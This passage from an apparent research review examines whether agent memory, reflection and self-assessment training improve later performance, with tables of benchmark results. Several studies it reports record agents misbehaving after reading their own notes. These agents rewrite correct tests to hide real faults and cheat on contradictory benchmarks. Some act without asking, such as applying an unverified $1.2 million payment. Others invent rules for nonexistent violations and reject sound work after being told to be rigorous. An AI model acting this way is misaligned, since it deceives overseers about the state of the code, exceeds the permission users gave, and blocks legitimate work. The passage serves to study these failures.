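Nakayashiki tried two changes to the writing instructions. One added a note asking the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, and to recommend something different only if it was not. This lowered the average rate of choosing the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%. It removed the problem for Gemini 3.8 Flash but did little for Kimi K3 and nothing for Mistral Large 4.

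The other change used the same instruction after successes and failures, and told the model to say so if nothing about the task needed to change. This lowered the rate to 3.1% and worked well for most of the affected models, though again not for Mistral Large 4. Because the two parts were tested together, the improvement can't be credited only to letting the model say that nothing needed to change.

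In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that the wording of a request can create a fault. They showed models the records of a simple board game and asked them to choose guards, which are software that blocks or repairs bad moves. Every move was legal, so the right choice was to add nothing that changed the game. One of the guards blocked violations of a "special rule" that did not exist.

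When the records had no notable pattern, the models chose that guard in none of 60 runs. When a few games happened to repeat a square, they chose it in 15 of 60, and some explained that the repeated moves probably broke a rule. GLM-5.1 accounted for 11 of the 15. The error disappeared when the instructions referred to "logged games" instead of "failing games", when they stated that the list of rules was complete, or when the pattern didn't resemble a familiar board game rule.

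In a process that ran repeatedly and could only add guards, invented failures came back despite neutral wording, and the guards accumulated. A night session that must produce a lesson every night is in a similar position. In the system that Zhu and colleagues built, the writer must propose at least one lesson for every task, but the reviewers may reject them all, so a task can end with no lesson.

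A model that is allowed to change nothing could also miss a real fault. The failures in Nakayashiki's study were all temporary, so it doesn't show whether such a model would notice that a tool had broken permanently. The shop should test either instruction on real faults as well as random crashes before using it.

Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 were both misled by lessons they had written themselves. But when Nakayashiki stored a bare instruction in memory to use the worse tool on every run, Kimi K3 never followed it and Grok 4.7 almost never did. Testing memory with planted commands would therefore not reveal the problem.

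### Sound lessons in the wrong situation

In one of Nakayashiki's examples, Qwen 3.8 Max gave the reasonable advice that if one backup tool fails, the agent should try the other in the same run. The next session used the other tool first, even though nothing had failed and the advice did not apply.

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of overgeneralisation in six models. In one experiment, an agent did ten routine repairs in which the code was correct and its test was out of date, so updating the test was right. The agent kept a note of what it had learned. It then faced a correct test that had caught a real fault in code it could not edit. In one case, the fault gave unknown users an administrator's rights. The agent should have left the test failing and reported the fault, but with the note in its context it often rewrote the test to accept the faulty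 result.

In another experiment, a user told the agent not to ask for confirmation during a small chore. After one such chore, deleting some benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a note that the user did not want to be asked before it acted. Its later task was to apply the settings for a simulated payment run that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. The agent raised the problem in all ten trials without the note, but applied the settings in all ten trials with it.

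The table compares agents that had no memory of the earlier work, agents that had its full transcript, and agents that had their own note about it. Unsafe actions are those the agent took in everyday tasks without first asking the user. Hidden faults are those that the final test no longer detected.

| Model | Unsafe actions: no memory | Transcript | Note | Hidden faults: no memory | Transcript | Note |
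|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 34% | 79% | 11% | 45% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 23% | 58% | 12% | 9% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% | 3% | 1% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% | 5% | 1% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Fable 5 did much better than the others, but a safety filter ended many of its sessions in the test-repair experiment, and Liang and colleagues counted those sessions as not hiding the fault. GPT-5.6, the only model from another company, hid 36% of faults without memory and 96% with its notes. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Greater ability didn't always help. On a benchmark whose tests contradict the instructions, notes from the same kind of repair raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but raised the weaker Sonnet 4.6's rate only slightly.

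Notes about feedback spread in the same way. After users described being harmed by feedback that had let errors through, the agents stored advice to be rigorous. Sonnet 5 then claimed to find flaws in 65% of sound arguments, and Opus 4.7 in 60%. Without memory, no model did so in more than 4%. A review that tells the coding agent to be more critical could therefore lead it to reject good fixes, and anyone counting only the bad fixes it caught would mistake this for progress.

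These figures show that an agent can fail at two separate points. It may drop a condition when it writes the note, as when permission for one deletion becomes permission for all actions. Or it may read a note that keeps the condition and still apply the advice more widely. The figures don't measure how often such failures happen in normal use, because Liang and colleagues chose later tasks in which the earlier advice did not apply.

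Better wording addresses only the first problem. Raters judged 93% of 599 permission notes to be broader than the user's instruction. But the notes that looked narrow still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. So even if a reviewer finds only careful, limited advice in the shop's memory file, the agent may still use it carelessly.

Keeping transcripts instead of notes usually reduced the harm, which supports storing records and discarding advice. But transcripts alone still raised unsafe actions by Sonnet 4.6 from almost none to 34%. Liang and colleagues suggest storing each memory with the situation it came from, and having the agent ask the user before a remembered preference leads to an irreversible action. They haven't tested either idea. Until someone does, the shop can try each important lesson on a few tasks where it shouldn't apply, and compare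 what the agent does with and without it.

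## Whether reflection raises later performance

Suppose the coding agent fails to fix a date bug, the night session writes a lesson about it, and the agent fixes the bug the next morning. The lesson may have helped, but the agent also got a second chance. A memory-free retry, in which the agent tries again without the lesson, separates the two effects. In tests that include one, reflection sometimes helps a lot, often makes no clear difference, and sometimes makes performance worse.

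### What a fair test needs

Say the agent has a 40% chance of fixing a particular bug each time it tries, and its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is then:

```
1 − (1 − 0.4)³ = 1 − 0.216 = 78%
```

Now suppose a second agent writes a lesson after each failure and fixes 70% of such bugs within three attempts. The lessons lowered the success rate by eight percentage points, because the first agent fixes 78% within three attempts without them. Comparing the second agent's 70% with the first agent's 40% on a single attempt would wrongly suggest a gain of 30 points. A fair comparison gives both agents the same number of attempts.

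Retries gain less than this in practice, because an agent fails some tasks on every attempt. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol eight attempts, without memory, at each of several hundred web tasks. It succeeded in 64.3% of its attempts and solved 73.6% of the tasks at least once. Independent attempts at that success rate would have solved nearly all of them. The nine-point rise is still large enough to be mistaken for learning, and Song and colleagues propose that any method for learning from experience be required to beat direct retries with the same feedback.

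The comparison agent also has to retry without any memory of its failed attempt. If it could read the transcript of that attempt, it might learn from it. A tie would then show only that a lesson is no better than a transcript, but a reader could wrongly conclude that experience is useless.

A single run of each agent can mislead too. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an agent without memory three times on the same 180 GitLab tasks, and its best and worst runs differed by 4.4 percentage points. With ReasoningBank, the gap was 7.8 points. Memory can widen the gap because the agent may store an early accident as a lesson. On some map tasks, the website failed to load and the agent estimated driving distances from straight-line distances. This occasionally gave an acceptable answer, so the agent stored the trick, and the earlier it did so, the more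 often it reused it. Repeated runs keep people from mistaking such luck for an effect of the method.

The order of the tasks matters because an agent learns from whatever comes first. Parts of WebArena, a set of 812 web tasks, start with easy ones. Without memory, the agent passed about 75% of the early tasks in those parts but fewer than 40% of the later ones. This order lets it collect sound lessons before the hard tasks arrive, but a shop's customers won't report bugs from easiest to hardest. Shuffling the tasks shows whether a gain depends on the easy start. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) therefore averages five runs of each system, in potentially different orders.

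It also helps to check whether the content of the lesson matters. Song and colleagues cite a study in which Zhao and colleagues replaced an agent's condensed experience with meaningless symbols and found that its success rate did not consistently fall. In cases where the success rate doesn't fall, the lesson's content can't be what improved performance.

### Reflection within one answer

The shortest form of reflection takes place before a model has finished answering. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues challenged the idea that this form works. Chen, Bai and Yuille summarise the finding in *The Compliance Trap* (2026) by saying that models cannot reliably correct errors in their reasoning without an external signal. Such a signal comes from outside the model, as a failed test does.

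Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write long drafts before answering and often re-examine a solution they have already reached. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of this re-examination in *First Try Matters*. They collected 3,427 drafts from each of eight open models on five sets of maths problems, and used another model to mark every line that gave a possible answer. They counted everything after the first such line as reflection.

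More than 90% of the reflections kept the answer the model already had, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens, but the final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first ones.

A model that gets most problems right at the first try should confirm most of its answers, so the 90% figure is not as bad as it sounds. The share of wrong answers that the model corrects is a more useful measure. Kang and colleagues also built a detector that stops a model as soon as it has written a possible answer. With the detector, Qwen3-8B used 30% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. The extra reasoning had therefore corrected 3.8 of every 19.1 answers that would otherwise have been wrong, or about a fifth. That may justify the extra tokens when mistakes have serious consequences. The models also distributed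 their effort poorly, since they reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them. The comparison also leaves out retries, so it doesn't show whether using the same tokens for a fresh attempt would have helped more.

Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) did include a retry in *Illusions of reflection*. They asked eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, to write new trick questions for a psychological test. In a well-known example from the test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to give the price of the ball. Most people want to answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Each new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it could not copy a published question.

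Three of the eight models also graded the questions. For each question that failed, the model wrote down what had gone wrong and how to avoid it. It then tried again four times: with its explanation in the prompt, with keywords from that explanation, with step-by-step instructions, and with only a request to replace the failed question.

The pass rate rose from 23% to 44%, but most of the improvement came from trying again. The 44% is an average over all four kinds of second attempt, and the plain retry did about as well as the attempts with keywords or instructions. Only the attempts with an explanation did better, by roughly one more valid question.

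Weatherhead and colleagues also looked at the 567 second attempts that failed, and found that 484 (85%) failed in the same way as the first attempt. Most failures were of a few common kinds, such as copying a known question, so 75% would have matched even if the second failures had been drawn at random from the same mix. The match rate was 89% for plain retries and 84% to 85% for the three kinds of reflection, so the written advice did little to stop a model from repeating its mistake.

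A model can state a rule and then break it. In one example, o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads that double in area every day and wrote that it was not part of the test, though it is one of the test's best-known questions. After the question failed, the model justified its choice again and submitted the same riddle.

The grading was imperfect, and human graders agreed with the models only moderately. The task was also unusual because the model could not run anything to check its work. A coding agent usually can, so the advice it writes after reading an error message is based on more information.

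### Further attempts at the same task

*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared reflection with memory-free retries when an agent could see how its attempt had gone. The agents worked on MiniWoB, which has short tasks on simple web pages, and WebShop, where they had to buy a product that matched a description. They had up to six attempts at each task and stopped at the first success. Every method started from the same recorded first attempt, so none could gain from a lucky start.

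Besides Reflexion, Bai and colleagues tested versions of two other methods. Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps rewriting a page of advice, and ACE adds entries to a playbook. Both were meant for learning across many tasks, but here they could learn only from failures at the current one. The last row is a method that Bai and colleagues designed themselves. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within six attempts:

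| Method | MiniWoB: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4 nano | GLM-4.7-FlashX | WebShop: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4 nano | GLM-4.7-FlashX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-free retry | 87.3 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 45 | 39 | 50 |
| Reflexion | 88.9 | 85.9 | 81.2 | 51 | 55 | 46 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 85.8 | 81.6 | 79.2 | 46 | 45 | 39 |
| ACE | 89.4 | 84.5 | 82.7 | 59 | 50 | 45 |
| VEX² | 93.9 | 87.0 | 84.1 | 61 | 56 | 58 |

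Reflexion beat the retry in four of the six settings and lost in two, both with GLM-4.7-FlashX. Its clearest gain was 16 points for GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop (95% interval 8 to 25), a real benefit from reading about past failures. Most of the other differences were small. WebShop had only 100 tasks, so Reflexion's four-point loss there could easily be chance. Dynamic Cheatsheet's losses with GLM-4.7-FlashX were statistically clear on both sets of tasks.

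The comparison gives every method the same number of attempts and the same step limit, but not the same amount of computation, since writing and reading reflections takes extra tokens. All three models are small or cheap, and the results don't show which column a stronger model would resemble.

A reflection can also commit the agent to one explanation of its failure. In one WebShop task, the agent with Reflexion kept the same explanation of its first failure for all six attempts and never succeeded. The agent without memory looked at a different product on its second attempt and bought the right one.

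### Varying how often an agent sees its reflections

Bai and colleagues reused two task sets from the original Reflexion experiments: household tasks in the ALFWorld simulation and HotPotQA questions that need several facts. An agent running on GPT-4o mini wrote a reflection after every failure. Before each new attempt, software randomly decided whether to show the agent its stored reflections, with the chance set at 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0%. This isolates the effect of reading reflections, because the agent, the first attempt and the number of attempts stayed the same.

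On the household tasks, the agent that always saw its reflections solved 76.1% by its third attempt and no more after that. The agent that never saw them finished at 74.6%. The one that saw them three times out of four did best, at 81.3%. On HotPotQA, the agent that always saw its reflections led by a point or two for most of the test but finished at 49%, against 50% for the agent that never did.

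The agent without reflections had started at 36% on those questions. If Bai and colleagues had tested only the reflecting agent, they would have seen its success rate rise from 36% to 49% and could have attributed to reflection a gain that retries also produced.

The advantage of hiding some reflections is less certain. Bai and colleagues found no statistically clear differences in final success. However, the 75% schedule's average success rate over all six attempts was 7.1 points higher than that of memory-free retries, with an interval from 0.9 to 13.3. This suggests that reflections can help an agent solve household tasks sooner, as long as it sometimes tries without them.

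The recorded actions help explain why reflections did so little. Across the schedules that showed reflections some of the time, the agent exactly repeated a failed sequence of actions in about 11% of household attempts when it could see its reflections and 38% when it couldn't. Exact repeats never succeeded, but attempts with a changed sequence succeeded only about a fifth of the time, and only 6% of the time on HotPotQA. Reflections were much better at getting the agent to change its actions than at helping it find ones that worked.

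Bai and colleagues also found that the agent that always saw its reflections solved 15 household tasks that the agent without them missed, and missed 13 that the other solved. They take this as evidence of a trade-off between using what an agent has learned and exploring alternatives. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because two runs without memory would also solve different tasks by luck. Running each schedule twice would show how much of the difference is luck.

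Their own method, VEX², builds on a trade-off. After a failure, the model lists several possible approaches and divides the remaining attempts among them. In one case, the agent chose the right colour of foundation but the purchase failed. With five attempts left, the model gave three to trying a different product in the same colour, two to rechecking the first product's options, and none to repeating the purchase. The next attempt succeeded.

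VEX² beat memory-free retries in all six settings, by 1.6 to 17 points, and the gains were statistically clear in the four settings without GLM-4.7-FlashX. With GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop, it solved every task that the retries solved, plus 17 more. Although these results come from the method's designers, they suggest an easy change to the night session: writing down two or three possible causes of the July failure instead of one, and saying which the agent should test first.

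### A stream of different tasks

Scheduled reflection has a harder job than Reflexion, since its lessons have to help with tasks the agent hasn't seen. Ye and colleagues tested two methods that attempt this, Agent Workflow Memory with its stored routines and ReasoningBank with its short pieces of advice. The agent, running on GPT-5-mini, worked through WebArena and VisualWebArena, a set of 910 tasks that also involve images. It did so in the default order and in two shuffled orders, with three runs of each. The table shows the percentage of tasks it completed:

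| Tasks and order | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, default | 54.8 | 54.1 | 56.3 |
| WebArena, first shuffle | 54.8 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| WebArena, second shuffle | 54.8 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| VisualWebArena, default | 54.9 | 54.5 | 55.6 |
| VisualWebArena, first shuffle | 54.9 | 52.4 | 56.0 |
| VisualWebArena, second shuffle | 54.9 | 52.9 | 56.4 |

Without memory, the agent does each task independently, so the order of the tasks doesn't affect its score. In the default order, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points on WebArena, but the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Three more runs of each agent brought the p-value down to 0.07, so there may be a small gain. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank scored an average of 4.5 points lower than the agent without memory. If the lessons had no effect, the score should have stayed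 at 54.8%, so they must have lowered it.

Shuffling did not hurt ReasoningBank on VisualWebArena, so the bad result does not hold for lessons in general. Ye and colleagues don't fully explain the difference.

Two other models behaved much as GPT-5-mini did on WebArena. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49% without memory, 51% with memory in the default task order, and 48% with memory in a shuffled order. With memory, GPT-OSS-120B stayed level in the default order and lost 3.6 points in the shuffled one. ReasoningBank had reported a rise from 46.7% to 53.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a slightly smaller set of tasks. GPT-5-mini scores about 55% on those tasks without memory, and Ye and colleagues think that lessons help less when the agent is already good. Some of the lessons may be redundant for a newer model. OpenAI and Google have released far stronger models than these.

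Ye and colleagues gave the lesson writer the benchmark's own grade for every task, so errors by a model acting as judge can't explain the harm. But the benchmark's grading was sometimes wrong too. It once rejected the correct answer "$0.00" because its rule required "0", and the agent then stored irrelevant advice about checking other accounts. Many of the lessons were plausible advice that did not fit the situation, such as using a programming interface when the agent had only a browser. When the writer also got the grading criteria, any error messages and a clearer description of what the agent could do, success in the first shuffled order rose from 49.8% to 52.7%, which was still below the result without memory.

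Ye and colleagues also tested a setup resembling the shop's night session. After each task, a separate reflection agent read the transcript, learned whether the task had succeeded, and edited a set of files that could include the main agent's instructions. On simulated office work with email, calendars and similar tools, this lowered the success rate of GPT-5.4-mini from 30.5% to 29.7% and that of GPT-OSS-120B from 24.5% to 22.3%. The reflection step helped in some kinds of work and hurt in others. More freedom to edit memory did not solve the problem in these tests.

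### What an agent does with bad advice

A lesson can do harm only if the agent follows it. Chen and colleagues measured how readily agents do so. They wrote a plausible but wrong piece of advice for each of 77 WebArena tasks on which memory was known to change the result. The advice mentioned real buttons and links on the website, so an agent could follow it, but doing so led to the wrong result. They compared each run with a run of the same model on the same task without memory.

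All five models took the bad advice as their first step in 63% to 72% of cases. The table covers only those cases:

| Model | Success without memory | Success after following bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 23% | 21% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 49% | 24% |

Chen and colleagues call this the compliance trap. The better models were about as likely to follow the advice as the weaker ones, and their higher scores could fall further. With so few tasks, only the differences for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B are statistically clear. The pattern was the same on a second benchmark of 231 longer tasks, which were not selected by how memory affected them. Bad advice lowered scores by between 9.5 and 26 points on that benchmark, and advice about an unrelated task on the same website made almost no difference.

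On WebArena, when bad advice led one of the two Qwen models off the path it would otherwise have taken, the model returned to it in only 7% to 15% of cases. Qwen3.5-27B did significantly worse when it saw the bad advice at every step than when it saw it only at the start. This matters for products that load memory into the standing instructions, because the agent then sees that memory throughout the session.

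Good advice had just as strong an effect, raising success on the longer tasks by 25 to 31 points. But people or a strong model had written it with access to the right solution, so the gain shows what a perfect lesson could achieve. An agent that has just failed is unlikely to write one. On 684 WebArena tasks, Chen and colleagues used lessons that the agents had generated themselves, and Qwen3.5-27B gained 1.7 points while Qwen3.5-9B lost 1.9. A stricter filter for relevance turned the larger model's gain into a loss.

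A warning to verify the memory before acting on it reduced the damage from bad advice by 17 points for Qwen3.5-27B, but it also cut the benefit of good advice by 11 points. The model became less willing to follow any advice. Trying each task without memory first and loading the advice only after a failure worked better. On WebArena, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 40.3% to 50.6%, whereas loading good advice every time raised it only to 41.6%. Second attempts without memory added just two or three points, so in this test the advice contributed more than the extra attempt. The shop could use the same rule whenever it has a test that reveals a failure and the first attempt does no damage.

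None of these models is among the strongest now available, and newer ones may judge advice better. In Nakayashiki's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never abandoned the better tool because of a lesson they had drawn from bad luck. However, they could see the tool's full record, whereas Chen and colleagues' agents had only the page and the advice.

### Clear gains with newer models

Two studies from October 2026 found substantial benefits with stronger models. Song and colleagues designed Hippo, a memory system that runs each task eight times with the same memory. A judge decides whether the result and reasoning of each attempt were sound. If all eight attempts pass, memory stays unchanged. Otherwise, a model compares the attempts and writes one lesson, including when it applies. Hippo then checks the lesson against similar ones in memory and adds or deletes entries as needed.

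The table shows the average success rate per attempt on 764 WebArena tasks. "More steps" is an agent without memory that could take 50 steps per attempt instead of 30:

| Model | No memory | More steps | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank | Hippo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.2 | 65.1 | 64.0 | 64.4 | 72.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 33.3 | 34.6 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.0 | 41.9 | 37.1 | 39.8 | 46.4 |
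| Qwen3.5-27B | 35.8 | 38.4 | 35.4 | 37.3 | 43.6 |

The two older methods did little for any model, as in Ye and colleagues' tests. Letting the agent work longer beat both every time. Hippo gained 7 to 9 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bug reports, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 81.5% to 88.5%. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but this result is good evidence that lessons can still help a capable model.

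Hippo's designers propose testing whether it beats direct retries. On the four websites for which they report retries, Hippo succeeded in 71.8% of its attempts, while the agent without memory solved 73.6% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts. These figures don't show whether Hippo passes the test, because they measure different things, and a user gains from eight attempts only if somebody can tell which one worked. A direct comparison would use the share of tasks that Hippo solves at least once in eight attempts.

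Retries can't explain the improvement on some tasks. One task asked the agent to create a GitLab project and add two people to it. The project page has a link that appears to be for adding team members but only opens the documentation. Seven of eight attempts failed. Hippo compared them with the one that succeeded and stored a lesson about the link and the right menu. On four similar tasks, the agent without memory failed all 32 attempts, while the agent with the lesson succeeded in all 32. The lesson worked so well partly because the tasks were nearly identical. A team whose agent does the same few jobs every week could hope for a similar benefit, but should expect less if every bug is new.

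Song and colleagues also changed how GPT-5.6 Sol wrote and stored its lessons:

| Lessons | Success on WebArena |
|---|---|
| None | 64.2% |
| One summary per attempt, only added | 61.3% |
| From comparing attempts, only added | 70.1% |
| From comparing attempts, with free rewriting of old entries | 54.6% |
| From comparing attempts, with old entries kept or deleted whole (Hippo) | 72.9% |

The same model did worse than with no memory when it wrote a separate lesson from each attempt, and much better when it compared attempts. This fits the earlier finding that one failure is seldom enough to identify its cause. The model did worst when it rewrote its notes freely, scoring almost ten points lower than with no memory. Any system that edits its notes every night should be tested for this kind of damage, though products differ in how they limit their edits.

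Harm from lessons may also take a long time to appear, so a short test of a memory system could easily miss it. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Sol worked through a sequence of 450 coding tasks. At intervals, Song and colleagues tested it on the first 50 tasks and on 50 new ones. Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank helped at first, but later the agent did worse with either of them than with no memory, on both sets. After 400 tasks, ReasoningBank had stored 665 entries and Hippo only 83. Hippo solved 82% of the new tasks, 22 points more than the better of the other two. This was one sequence of tasks, so another order might give different figures.

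Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, took a different approach and made sure that there was something to learn. They wrote 20 text games with hidden rules that no model could know in advance. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Agents played each game five or ten times, in three separate trials, and differed only in what they carried from one game to the next. These are the average scores on a normalised scale, along with the average of each trial's best score:

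| Carried over | Claude Opus 5: average | Best | Kimi K3: average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.6 | 53.4 | 31.9 | 54.7 |
| Full record of earlier games | 48.2 | 60.9 | 48.0 | 63.3 |
| Reflexion's lessons | 48.8 | 64.8 | 40.4 | 61.6 |
| ReasoningBank's lessons | 45.3 | 60.2 | 40.1 | 59.9 |
| Workflows from successful games | 37.8 | 50.7 | 37.0 | 56.1 |

The first row shows retries without memory, which Reflexion clearly beat with both models. The best scores are the fairest comparison because they count the retrying agent's luckiest game, and Reflexion still led by 7 to 11 points. The retrying agent is at a great disadvantage here because it has to rediscover the rules in every game.

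With Opus 5, the full record did about as well as Reflexion's lessons, and with Kimi K3 it did better on average. So the agents gained from experience, but it is less clear that writing lessons about it helped. Li and colleagues suggest that a record lets an agent revise a wrong conclusion, while a lesson may keep only the conclusion. In a game about combining ingredients, for example, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions responded to one failed combination by adding a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. Ye and colleagues saw something similar on business software tasks, where a method that shows the agent whole transcripts of past tasks scored 33.2%, compared with 31.1% for ReasoningBank and 29.7% without memory.

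Full records become too long for the context after enough tasks, so an agent that works for months has to select from them or condense them. The software around the model also affected scores. In OpenCode, a coding tool that let the models decide when to look at earlier feedback or run a calculation, Opus 5 averaged 53.8 and Kimi K3 averaged 50.2. Both scored higher than with any method in the table. The newer Opus 5.5 reached 61.0 there.

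Both studies suggest that a lesson helps most when it contains a fact the model could not have worked out, such as where a misleading link goes. A strong coding model would learn nothing from "Test date changes carefully," but it might save an hour if told that the tests beside the sales report contain only winter orders.

### The figures for Claude Managed Agents

Anthropic published two encouraging results when it introduced dreaming. One comes from Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. With dreaming, Harvey's agents remembered things like workarounds for certain file types and quirks of particular tools, and their completion rates rose about sixfold in Harvey's tests.

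A completion rate can't exceed 100%, so the starting rate was at most about 17%. Agents that fail five times out of six may well be running into the same few obstacles. If they can't open a common type of file, one note about a workaround could let them complete most of their tasks. A sixfold rise is therefore plausible, and the notes are the same kind that helped in the GitLab and game experiments. An agent that already completes 80% of its tasks could raise its rate by at most a quarter.

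The announcement doesn't give the starting rate, the model, or the number of tasks or runs. It also doesn't mention any retries without memory, or whether the agents without dreaming could keep their own notes. The figure may therefore combine the effects of having any memory, reviewing it on a schedule, and trying similar tasks again. Even if memory explains the whole rise, a person might have achieved as much by writing the same workarounds into the agent's instructions.

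The other result comes from a separate feature called outcomes, in which a developer describes what a good result looks like and a grader checks the agent's work against that description. The grader has its own context, so it doesn't see the agent's reasoning. If something is missing, the grader identifies it and the agent tries again. In Anthropic's tests, this feature raised the success rate by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. Success at making Word documents rose by 8.4% and at making slides by 10.1%.

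"Up to" means 10 points was the best case. The agent also gets a written standard, an outside opinion and further passes at the work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the grader's effect. To do that, Anthropic would have to compare this agent with one that has the same standard and number of passes but checks its own work. Still, the result fits the other evidence. Feedback about a specific fault gives the agent something to correct, and in the trick-question experiment, models without such feedback mostly repeated their mistakes.

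Outcomes improves the current piece of work and leaves nothing behind for the next task, so its figures are no evidence for dreaming.

The shop could test dreaming on its own work fairly easily, because a dream leaves the old memory store unchanged. The developer could take 50 recent tickets in random order and run each three times with the old store, the new store and no store. If the agent does best with the new store, the next step is to read the entries that the successful sessions loaded to see whether a few of them account for the difference.

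## Improving self-assessment by training and by outside predictors

Tallies and written lessons don't change the model. The shop's developer could instead train the model to judge its own chances, or fit a separate predictor that estimates the probability of success from a record of the agent's work. Both take much more work than recalibrating the agent's own estimates. But recalibration can't improve how well an agent ranks its tasks by likelihood of success, so the main benefit to look for in either method is better discrimination.

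### How training puts its own labels out of date

Suppose the agent can fix 60 of 100 old bugs, and the developer trains its model to predict which ones. The same weights produce both the predictions and the fixes, so training may change both. If the agent can fix only 20 of the bugs afterwards, its predictions could match all 100 training labels and still be wrong about at least 40 of the bugs.

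Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, measured this effect in six open models, four from the Qwen3 family and two from OLMo2. Before working on a question, the model had to choose between solving it and delegating it to a stronger system:

```
LABEL    original model tries each question 5 times
           maths:   "solve" if at least 1 answer is right
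           science: "solve" if at least 3 answers are right
TRAIN    model learns to choose "solve" or "delegate"
RETEST   trained model tries the test questions 5 times, giving new labels
SCORE    judgement: choices against the new labels
         ability:   success against the original model's
```

The science rule is stricter because those questions were multiple choice, where guessing often works. The maths rule is loose enough that a model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would get the label "solve" 67% of the time, so the label doesn't mean that a single attempt will probably succeed.

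Yang and colleagues compared two kinds of training. In supervised training, the model learned to reproduce either the label alone or a rationale followed by the label. The rationale was written by the original model or by a stronger one. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own rationale and choice, and got a reward of +1 if the choice matched the label and −1 if it didn't.

These are averages over the six models. Judgement is a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising solvable and unsolvable questions, so a model can't do well by always choosing "solve":

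| Training | Maths: judgement | Maths: ability kept | Science: judgement | Science: ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 100% | 0.48 | 100% |
| Supervised, label only | 0.48 | 33.7% | 0.39 | 19.9% |
| Supervised, own rationale | 0.71 | 88.4% | 0.61 | 87.6% |
| Supervised, stronger model's rationale | 0.71 | 90.5% | 0.62 | 82.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.82 | 100.8% | 0.64 | 102.0% |

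In maths, training on bare labels left four of the six models with only 2% to 13% of their ability. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B kept 89% and 84%, and their judgement came close to what reinforcement learning achieved. Reinforcement learning didn't always produce the best judgement. On science, both kinds of training with rationales gave Qwen3-14B slightly better judgement but reduced its ability by 5% to 8%.

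Part of the explanation could be that reinforcement learning included a penalty for moving far from the original model. Yang and colleagues tried adding that penalty, and other ways of protecting ability, to supervised training. On maths, with the two smallest Qwen models, the methods that kept at least 90% of ability reached a judgement score of 0.62 to 0.75, compared with 0.84 and 0.85 for reinforcement learning in the same test. So preserving ability doesn't explain all of reinforcement learning's advantage.

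A model can also attempt about the right number of questions but misjudge which ones it can solve. After training on a stronger model's rationales, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the maths questions and was able to solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its choices were right, fewer than if it had always chosen "solve". With reinforcement learning, 87.8% were right.

The better choices were useful in practice. When a much larger Qwen model answered the questions that Qwen3-4B declined, accuracy on maths rose from 69% to 80%. Sending the larger model the same number of randomly chosen questions gave 72%, and sending it every question gave 86%.

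These are small models by current standards, and each task was a question with one answer. An agent can take dozens of steps to fix a bug, so attempting every bug five times would take far more compute than answering a maths question five times. It is not known whether reinforcement learning would protect ability equally well on such work.

### A reward for honest probabilities

A probability tells the developer more than a choice between solving and delegating, but ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model no reason to state an honest one. It rewards right answers and nothing else. An agent that fixes 60% of date bugs earns an average of 0.6 per bug whether it claims to be 60% or 99% sure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, argue that this encourages confident guessing, and propose subtracting a Brier penalty:

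```
reward = y − (q − y)²
```

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated probability. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the average reward is:

```
p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]  =  p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)]
                             =  p² − (q − p)²
```

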